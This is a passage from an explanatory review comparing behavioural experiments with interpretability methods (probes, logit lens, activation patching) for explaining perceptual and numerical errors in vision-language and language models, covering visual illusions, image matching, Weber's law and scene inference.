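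In another test, the images contained only the inducers, such as the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure without the lines. GPT-5 still answered every time that the two lines were equal, which Sun and colleagues call pure hallucination. But the required format allowed only yes or no, which left no way to report that the lines were missing, and GPT-5 might have compared the gaps between the fins. Memory also seems to matter more for some figures than others. Qwen3-VL-235B was right on 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer figures and on none of the altered Ebbinghaus figures.

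### An illusion that the models could not name

A model is less likely to recall an answer or a rule if the illusion is obscure. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a figure published in 2018 by Watanabe, who also ran the ladder study. A short line slopes upwards at 23.5° inside a circle at the lower left, and 11 dots form a column on the right. The line, if extended, would hit the top dot, but people tend to choose a dot nearer the middle.

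The researchers asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. They summarised the two answers, Q1 and Q2, in an illusion index,

((Q1 − 1) + (11 − Q2)) / 2,

which is 0 if both answers are correct and 10 if both name the bottom dot.

| | Average answer from the top | Average answer from the bottom | Illusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
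| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

All five models erred in the same direction as humans. But the correct dot is at the end of the column, so they could not have erred in the other direction, as Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge. Always choosing the middle dot gives an index of exactly 5, and random guessing gives 5 on average. Three of the models were within 0.2 of this value. Random guessing is unlikely, because it would have selected the top dot in about 27 of the 299 valid trials, and the models selected it in only two. It remains possible that the models preferred numbers in the middle of the range.

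The answers from the two directions make this more plausible for some models. Claude's average was about 4 whether it counted from the top or the bottom, although the fourth dot from the bottom is the eighth from the top. This looks more like a preference for a number than a judgement of position. Gemini was much more consistent, with its two averages corresponding to positions 7.1 and 7.0 from the top. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered about 5 in both directions, which could be a preference for the number 5, but dots near the middle have similar numbers from either end. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked for the slant of a surface mostly gave a few round values, such as 0° or 45°, even though probes could read the geometry from their image encoders.

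In one informal test that avoided numbers, ChatGPT's image generator was asked to add a star to the dot that the line would hit. It put the star near the sixth dot and kept the line at almost the right angle. This is a single picture, and the sixth dot is the middle one.

The models are less likely to have recalled this figure than the famous ones. In 80 attempts, four models never named it, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures every time. The test is uninformative for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, because it named the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff figures in only 2 of 20 attempts each and never named the Kanizsa figure. The models may also have used what they knew about a similar illusion. Their most common wrong answer was Poggendorff, another illusion about how a line continues.

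Changing the prompt made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its average answer from the top was 5.45 without extra instructions, 5.35 when the prompt named the illusion, and 5.20 with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge. Adding one of 390 short descriptions, for example of life in dense fog, did not help either. Only revealing the correct answer brought the average close to 1 (1.35). Watanabe and colleagues see this as a parallel to human illusions, which also persist despite knowledge. But a tendency to choose middle numbers might persist in the same way.

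Before anyone looked inside the model, behavioural tests had shown a large, stable error that probably did not come from memorising this figure. They had not established that the error was specifically human-like, and they could not show whether the encoder had passed on the line's angle correctly.

### From the encoder to the last layer

Watanabe and colleagues next examined the internals of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose weights are public. They trained linear probes on the encoder's activations for 68 images with lines at 17 different angles. The probes recovered the angle with an average error of 2.2°, or 2.4° after the step that merges patches for the language model. Another probe predicted which dot the line pointed to with an average error of 0.6 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots from the top and 5.6 from the bottom.

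This is direct evidence against a distorting encoder, at least for this model and figure, and behaviour could not have provided it. The margin may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tested a probe on one image after training it on the other 67, three of which had the same angle. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which examines another Qwen2.5-VL model, avoids a similar problem by keeping both images of a matched pair out of the training set. The probes also learned from labelled examples, which the model did not have.

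To follow the answer through the language model, the researchers wrote the beginning of its reply and applied the logit lens to each of its 64 layers. They compared the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 in ten runs for each beginning:

| Beginning of the reply | Middle layers | Final probability of "1" | Final probability of "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | "1" leads | 0.04 | 0.29 |
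| "The line would hit dot number" | "1" leads | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| "The topmost dot is the" | "1" leads | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "The number five is the" | "5" leads | 0.03 | 0.86 |

In the first three cases, the probability of "1" rose steeply between layers 35 and 45, and "1" was briefly the most likely answer, at about 0.4 to 0.5. When the reply began as a visual judgement (the first two rows), later layers replaced "1" with a spread of answers centred on 5. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model finds the correct answer and then overwrites it with a human-like one, which is the third explanation.

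The readings clearly show the overwriting, but they show less clearly that the "1" came from the image. The picture was the same in every run, so the correct answer was always 1. The model may start from "1" because it is a common default when a number is expected, or because it is also the first digit of 10 and 11. The third row doesn't rule this out, since a model can complete "The topmost dot is the" without looking at the line. A better test would apply the logit lens to lines that point at other dots. If the middle layers contain the model's visual estimate, the leading digit should change with the angle.

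Even then, neither the lens nor the probes would show that the model uses this information. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that information a model does use may also not rank highly in the lens. Finding a distortion in the encoder would not have settled the question either. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) found that networks trained to remove noise from images contain activations that respond to illusions. Inserting these activations while the networks generated other images did not measurably change the pixels.

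Activation patching could test whether Qwen uses its accurate information, by copying middle-layer activations from a picture whose line points at the eighth dot into a run on the original picture. The final probabilities should move towards higher numbers if later layers base their answer on a visual estimate, even a distorted one, and stay near 5 if the answer reflects only a preference for the middle of the range.

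So far, the internal evidence covers only one figure and one open model. Watanabe and colleagues note that extending it to the commercial models relies on those models behaving similarly to the open one. That similarity is limited, since GPT-5.5 chose dots near the bottom of the column while Qwen chose dots close to the middle.

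## Comparing behavioural inferences with evidence from inside the model

For the Watanabe illusion, linear probes answered a question that behaviour had left open, namely whether the image encoder had passed on the angle of the line. Researchers have also combined behavioural and internal methods in studies of visual matching, number comparison and scene recognition. The two approaches differ in what they need and what they can establish:

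| | Behavioural experiments | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Access required | inputs and outputs, ideally with log-probabilities | weights and activations |
| Candidates that can be separated | mechanisms that predict different outputs | also mechanisms with the same outputs but different activations |
| Causal tests | changing the image, the wording or the amount of reasoning | also changing activations or weights at a chosen place |
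| Main cost | many queries and carefully matched stimuli | labelled data, control experiments and computing time |
| Closed models | possible for any user | possible only for the company that owns the model |
| Typical mistake | blaming the wrong stage for an error | finding information that the model does not use |

Studying a model's internals can take little computing time. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026), a detailed study of how open models compare two images, took about 90 hours on graphics processors, mainly a single one. Much of the work went into control experiments, because a successful probe is easy to misread.

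### Missing or unused information

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used 51 tests and found deficits in low- and mid-level vision in three closed models, but could not show at which stage the deficits arise. It notes that a model might misjudge a line's length because its language model makes poor use of an accurate encoding, and cites work on open models that supports this.

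*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that four closed models failed at simple questions about lines and circles. Linear probes trained on the encoders of two small open models were at least 99.47% accurate on two of the tasks, one about a pair of circles and one about counting the intersections in a line chart. Such drawings vary in only a few ways, which makes probing easy, but the probes could not have succeeded if the encoders had discarded the information needed to answer.

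*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own encoders on six tasks. Each model combined one of four encoders with the language model Vicuna. The developers had kept the encoders frozen while they trained the connecting network, so the encoder inside each model was identical to the one tested alone. In one task, low-level matching, a photograph has a reference dot, and a second photograph of the same scene, in different light or from another angle, has four dots labelled A to D. The model must choose the dot that marks the same point as the reference dot. To test the encoder alone, without further training, the researchers compared the vector of the patch at the reference dot with the vectors at the four options and picked the most similar.

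These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text:

| Task | Encoder alone | Model with this encoder | Same model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts of different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Judging which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Finding the odd one out among 3D objects | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

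The model did no better than chance on the first two tasks, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, even though its encoder could do the matching. The models also chose each letter about as often with a blank image as with the real one, which suggests that their answers mostly reflected a bias towards certain letters.

The size of the gap is somewhat misleading, because the researchers supplied the dots' locations in the encoder test, while the model had to find the dots, read their labels and then compare them. For depth, they also trained an additional network on the encoder's output. But the gap is too large and too consistent for these advantages to easily explain all of it.

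Fu and colleagues then looked for where the model goes wrong. The patch vectors stayed useful for matching as they passed through the connecting network and most of the language model's layers, so the information had not been lost on the way. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connecting network. One measure compared how often the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was correct, where 0 is a perfect match. On the task of matching parts of different objects, this distance fell from 0.34 to 0.08 after they fine-tuned the language model, but was 0.39 after they fine-tuned the encoder.

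*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) goes further and finds that the language model refines the visual information it receives. This result compares the encoder's output with the best of many places inside the language model, which exaggerates the improvement. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of the attention in three models and concluded that a strong language model can make up for weak visual features. If so, the language model can do work that the encoder has left undone, and the boundary between the two is not a fixed boundary between processing stages.

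### Estimating how many errors are failures of use

Probes make mistakes, so their success rate can differ from the share of errors in which a model failed to use evidence it had encoded. Veikherman and colleagues tried to put limits on this share. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. One probe applied the logit lens to the image tokens and tested whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above its competitors at the object's location. A second probe tested whether the model had located the object. Both probes gave positive results in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

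The researchers set a lower limit on the share of errors that are failures to use available evidence. They added noise to the object, which weakens the evidence without removing it, and assumed that the probes find nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as they do on these noisy images. The published limit for LLaVA corresponds to finding nothing in about 69.3% of the noisy images. The probes find nothing in 15.6% of all errors, so at most 15.6/69.3, or 22.5%, of the errors can lack evidence, and at least 77.5% are failures of use. For Qwen, the lower limit is 61.0%.

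The assumption is plausible but may be wrong. Bananas are usually yellow, so a probe might find "yellow" at a banana's location even if the encoder had lost the banana's colour. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so the noisy images would underestimate how often the probe does this. The true share of unused evidence could therefore be below the limit.

An intervention gives some independent support. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the object, the model corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also improved accuracy in four model families by highlighting regions that the models' deeper layers had attended to. But in the first experiment, about three-quarters of the errors in which the probes had found evidence remained. Either something other than weak attention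 kept the model from using the evidence, or the probes overestimated how often usable evidence was present.

Negative results from probes are harder to interpret than positive ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests 14 frozen encoders and compares each probe with 1,000 versions trained on shuffled answers. It cautions that a probe that does no better than these versions may have failed only because it received an average over the image. Averaging can hide a detail that a language model could still find in a single patch.

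### Equal accuracy, two points of failure

Zhang showed most clearly that a model's final answer is not enough to identify its internal processing stages. As in the matching tasks above, a model saw a reference in one image and chose its counterpart from four options in another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the first image did not change the encoder's output for the second, so the encoder processes the images separately and any comparison between them must happen in the language model.

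Zhang trained a probe at the position where the model is about to write its answer. Unlike the encoder test in the earlier study, this probe had no information about where to look. In a second experiment, Zhang disrupted 32 attention heads through which the second image receives information from the first, by making them spread their attention evenly over the first image. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

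| Task | Model's answer | Probe at the answer position | Drop in accuracy after disrupting the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an identical squiggle | 41% | 64% | 17.2 points |
| Finding the same point in another photograph | 77% | 80% | 32.2 points |
| Finding the same part of a different object | 44% | 43% | 2.2 points |

The model's accuracy is about the same for squiggles as for parts of different objects, but the two failures look different inside the model. For squiggles, the heads compare the images and the result reaches the answer position, where a probe can read it much more often than the model reports it. For object parts, the result never reaches the answer position. The image tokens contain the relevant information, since a probe given the locations was 16 points more accurate than the one at the answer position, but the heads hardly compare it.

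The extra capacity of a trained probe can't explain the gap for squiggles, because the same kind of probe had almost no advantage on the other two tasks. Correcting for the model's preference for certain letters still left a gap of 21 points. But when Zhang removed the signal that the probe was reading, or made it two to four times as strong, the model's accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, so the answer the probe found played no detectable part in the output.

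Zhang's conclusion that the model compares identical shapes but does not use the result is slightly too strong. Disrupting the heads reduced accuracy on the squiggles from 41.2% to 24.0%, which is about chance, so the model's above-chance accuracy depended on the comparison. The model apparently uses part of the result, through a route that the probe did not identify.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models match things by their names and therefore neglect visual details of shapes that have none. In Zhang's experiments, names improved Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, but they improved the probe's accuracy by nearly the same amount. The gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's differed by only 1.8 points between squiggles and familiar shapes, so a lack of names does not explain that gap.

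One of Zhang's tests used behaviour alone. With familiar shapes, the model named the reference correctly about 82% of the time, and it always found a shape's letter when told the shape's name. If it answered the full question by doing these two steps in order, it should have been right about 82% of the time, but it managed only 63%. The problem therefore lies in combining the steps. Anyone could run the same test on a closed model.

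### Was "low-level deficit" the right reading?

The term "low-level deficit" reasonably describes the questions that models get wrong, but there is little evidence that the failure occurs at an early stage of processing. The internal studies repeatedly found information in the encoder or the image tokens that the models' answers did not reflect. However, these studies cover different models and mostly different tasks from the 51-test study, so they show that such a failure can occur late in processing, but not that it did in GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

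Encoders also have weaknesses, so each type of error needs its own test. Fu and colleagues point out that people judge three-dimensional shapes better than current encoders do, and in their tests of InternVL, the full model also failed a task that its encoder could not do.

Finding which part of a model responds best to training is also a risky way to locate a fault. Zhang trained only the 32 heads that compare images, and accuracy at matching object parts rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so the improvement doesn't prove that the image-comparing heads were at fault. Training those heads instead of random ones added only about 3.6 points. The same caution applies to the fine-tuning results in *Hidden in plain sight*, because a language model might learn to work around a problem that began elsewhere.

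### Weber's law in language models

Weber's law states that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the starting amount:

ΔS/S = k.

If k is 0.20, a person can just distinguish 10 dots from 12, and 100 from 120. A traditional explanation is that the brain represents amounts on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. If a language model's errors follow the same law, one might infer that it first converts numbers to such a scale and then compares them.

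Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested both parts of this inference. The main behavioural task was to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". To measure the internal geometry, Cacioli gave the models 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in simple sentences and recorded the distances between their activations. Two of the formulas fitted to these distances were

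linear: d = a + b × |n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic: d = a + b × |log n₁ − log n₂|,

where d is the distance between the activations for the numbers n₁ and n₂, and a and b are constants.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with mixed formats | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Weber fraction k | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy with plain digits | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Later layers where the logarithmic formula fits better than the linear one | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 14 |

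The geometry was logarithmic in all three models, but only Llama and Qwen made errors that depended on the ratio between the quantities. Mistral's errors depended more on the absolute difference. The activations give no evidence that Mistral represents numbers on a different scale, though someone who saw only its answers might have concluded that it does. The Weber fractions are rough estimates. Their 95% confidence intervals were 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen, both wider than the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25.

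Cacioli attributes Mistral's behaviour to a faulty readout: the model represents numbers well but cannot use them for comparisons. The main evidence is Mistral's 50% accuracy with plain digits, which resulted from a preference for one answer position. However, Llama and Mistral both compared digits with at least 97.6% accuracy elsewhere in the study. Mistral can evidently compare numbers, so the wording or format of the question may have caused the failure.

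The geometry was also logarithmic for durations and distances, yet both Llama and Mistral were at chance when comparing them. The questions mixed units, as in comparing a year with 200 days, and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not close together, so the models may have failed to convert the units. The result could also mean that a model can have an orderly internal scale without being able to use it. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

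To test whether the logarithmic scale affects comparisons, Cacioli shifted the activations in the direction that best predicted a number's logarithm and measured the change in the model's answer probabilities. At layer 5 of Llama, where the geometry was weaker, the average change was 0.028, about four times as large as for random directions. At layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, it was only 1.2 times as large as for random directions. The paper reports the change at layer 23 as both 0.001 and 0.011, but either value is smaller than the change at layer 5. In Mistral, the effect was also larger in an earlier layer, but the ratios to random directions were much closer, at 2.9 and 2.3.

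So the comparison apparently doesn't happen in the layer with the tidiest scale, at least in Llama. Cacioli acknowledges a weakness in this evidence. Each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, and there were only 26 magnitudes to predict, so a regression can fit them perfectly in many ways. Another direction at layer 23 might have changed the answers. The later layers may also use the scale in a way that a push in one direction does not disturb.

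The behavioural results show that two of the models are sensitive to ratios, and the geometry shows that the later layers of all three separate numbers by ratio. Neither result shows that this separation causes the sensitivity, and the intervention gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### Guessing a scene from one object

A person who sees only a bathtub can guess that it belongs in a bathroom and that the bathroom is indoors. A model might do this in three stages, identifying first the object, then the scene and finally whether the scene is indoors. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) collected evidence on this in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*. They showed LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B objects from 1,004 photographs, with the rest of each picture in grey, and asked separately about the object, the scene and whether the scene was indoors or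 outdoors.

| | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scene when the object was right | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Correct scene when the object was wrong | 41.8% | 31.0% |
| Correct indoor/outdoor answer when the object was right | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| Correct indoor/outdoor answer when the object was wrong | 88.7% | 67.1% |

With eight scenes to choose from, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The models identified the scene much more often than this, even when they misidentified the object. Each wrong object option came from one of the other seven scenes, so a model that inferred the scene from its chosen object should usually have got the scene wrong too. This is fairly good evidence against a strict sequence in which the model names the object and then infers the scene from that name. It does not rule out that the model recognised the object well enough to infer the scene but then chose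 the wrong name.

Objects that occur mainly in one kind of scene made the scene easier to name. Object size mattered most for judging whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. In LLaVA, increasing the size by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about six. But size also helped both models name the scene, so its effect was not selective in Sternberg's sense.

Vilas and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the image patches and checked at each layer how well the score for the correct word predicted a correct answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For scenes, the value was already 0.67 in LLaVA and 0.63 in InternVL at the first layer and later rose to about 0.8 in both. For "indoor" and "outdoor", it began near chance in InternVL and reached 0.85 around layers 25 to 28. In LLaVA, it stayed below chance in most layers, although the model answered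 the indoor/outdoor question correctly 93.8% of the time.

Both the behaviour and the internal measurements indicate that the two judgements draw on partly different information. The order in which information appears in InternVL is compatible with the model first identifying the scene and then working out whether it is indoors. But the researchers did not alter any activations, so they could not test whether the later information depends on the earlier. LLaVA's result shows even more clearly that information can be present when the word for it is absent from the logit lens, because the model must have had the information to give so many correct answers.

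### Many explanations of one small network

Internal evidence can also leave several explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. This function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are different ways to build it from simpler logical operations, for instance:

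(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively using two common strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that gave the same answers as the whole network when they removed everything else. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation to each unit. An interpretation was consistent if running the network and then translating its activations into 0s and 1s gave the same result as translating first and then applying the logical operations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

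A single unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 or 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If every value above 0.3 counts as 1, the unit computes OR. If only values above 0.7 count as 1, it computes AND. The interpretation of the next layer can rule out one of these choices, but often does not.

In the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and searched for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested each match with activation patching and counted it as perfect if the output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two of 56 possible algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each of the two.

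The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the units had less freedom, but did not make the explanation unique.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the circuits and interpretations overlap. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which place few restrictions on an explanation. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might rule out many of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks may not be representative, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger ones. In one test, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger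 network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

This ambiguity differs from the one that He and colleagues demonstrated with the loop and the chain, where the experimenter lacked information about what happened inside. Here, the researchers knew every weight and activation, and the remaining question was how to describe them. Some of the disagreement may therefore matter little for processing stages. For example, both formulas for XOR need an intermediate step, although they differ in what that step computes.

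Large models also present a practical difficulty. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Internal analysis is therefore better treated as a further test of behavioural inferences than as a definitive check on whether they are correct.

### Combining the two approaches

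Behavioural experiments are an easy way to find patterns that need explaining and to propose a processing stage that could produce them. The proposal should include a prediction about the inside of the model, such as that one result appears before another or that disrupting certain attention heads will impair one task but not another. Researchers can test this on an open model. If the prediction holds, they can work out how else the mechanism would affect the model's answers and look for those effects in closed models.

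Zhang's study suggests a possible signature of this kind. Normally, only the reference has a visible marker in the first image, and even the wrong options in the second image attend to it. When Zhang added identical, unlabelled markers at the places that correspond to the wrong options, those options shifted their attention to their own places. In one example, a wrong option's attention to the reference fell from 38% to 8%, and the model switched to that option. Anyone could add such markers to images for a closed model and count how often its answer changes. Zhang did not do this, and one example does not show how much the markers would affect accuracy even in Qwen, so the experiment would have to start with Qwen.

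A closed model that shows the same signature need not have the same mechanism, because other mechanisms may produce it too. Suppose that a closed model has a 50% chance of sharing the open model's mechanism. If the signature appears in 90% of models with this mechanism and in 60% of models with a different one, finding it raises the probability only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If it appears in 5% of the other models, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. This is why the regular drops in accuracy that revealed patch widths are convincing. Low accuracy at matching, or an error in the same direction as people's, is much less specific.

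Not finding a signature can be more informative. With the first set of numbers, it lowers the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. This assumes that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the signature and that the closed model understood the task. Mistral's trouble with plain digits shows that a model may not understand the task.

Nobody knows these percentages, and a handful of open models is a poor basis for estimating them. Open models can also differ in ways that don't show in their answers. After Zhang trained the comparison heads, both Qwen and InternVL became much better at matching object parts. Restoring the original attention from the second image to the first in these heads removed 35–42% of the improvement in Qwen, but only about 5% in InternVL.
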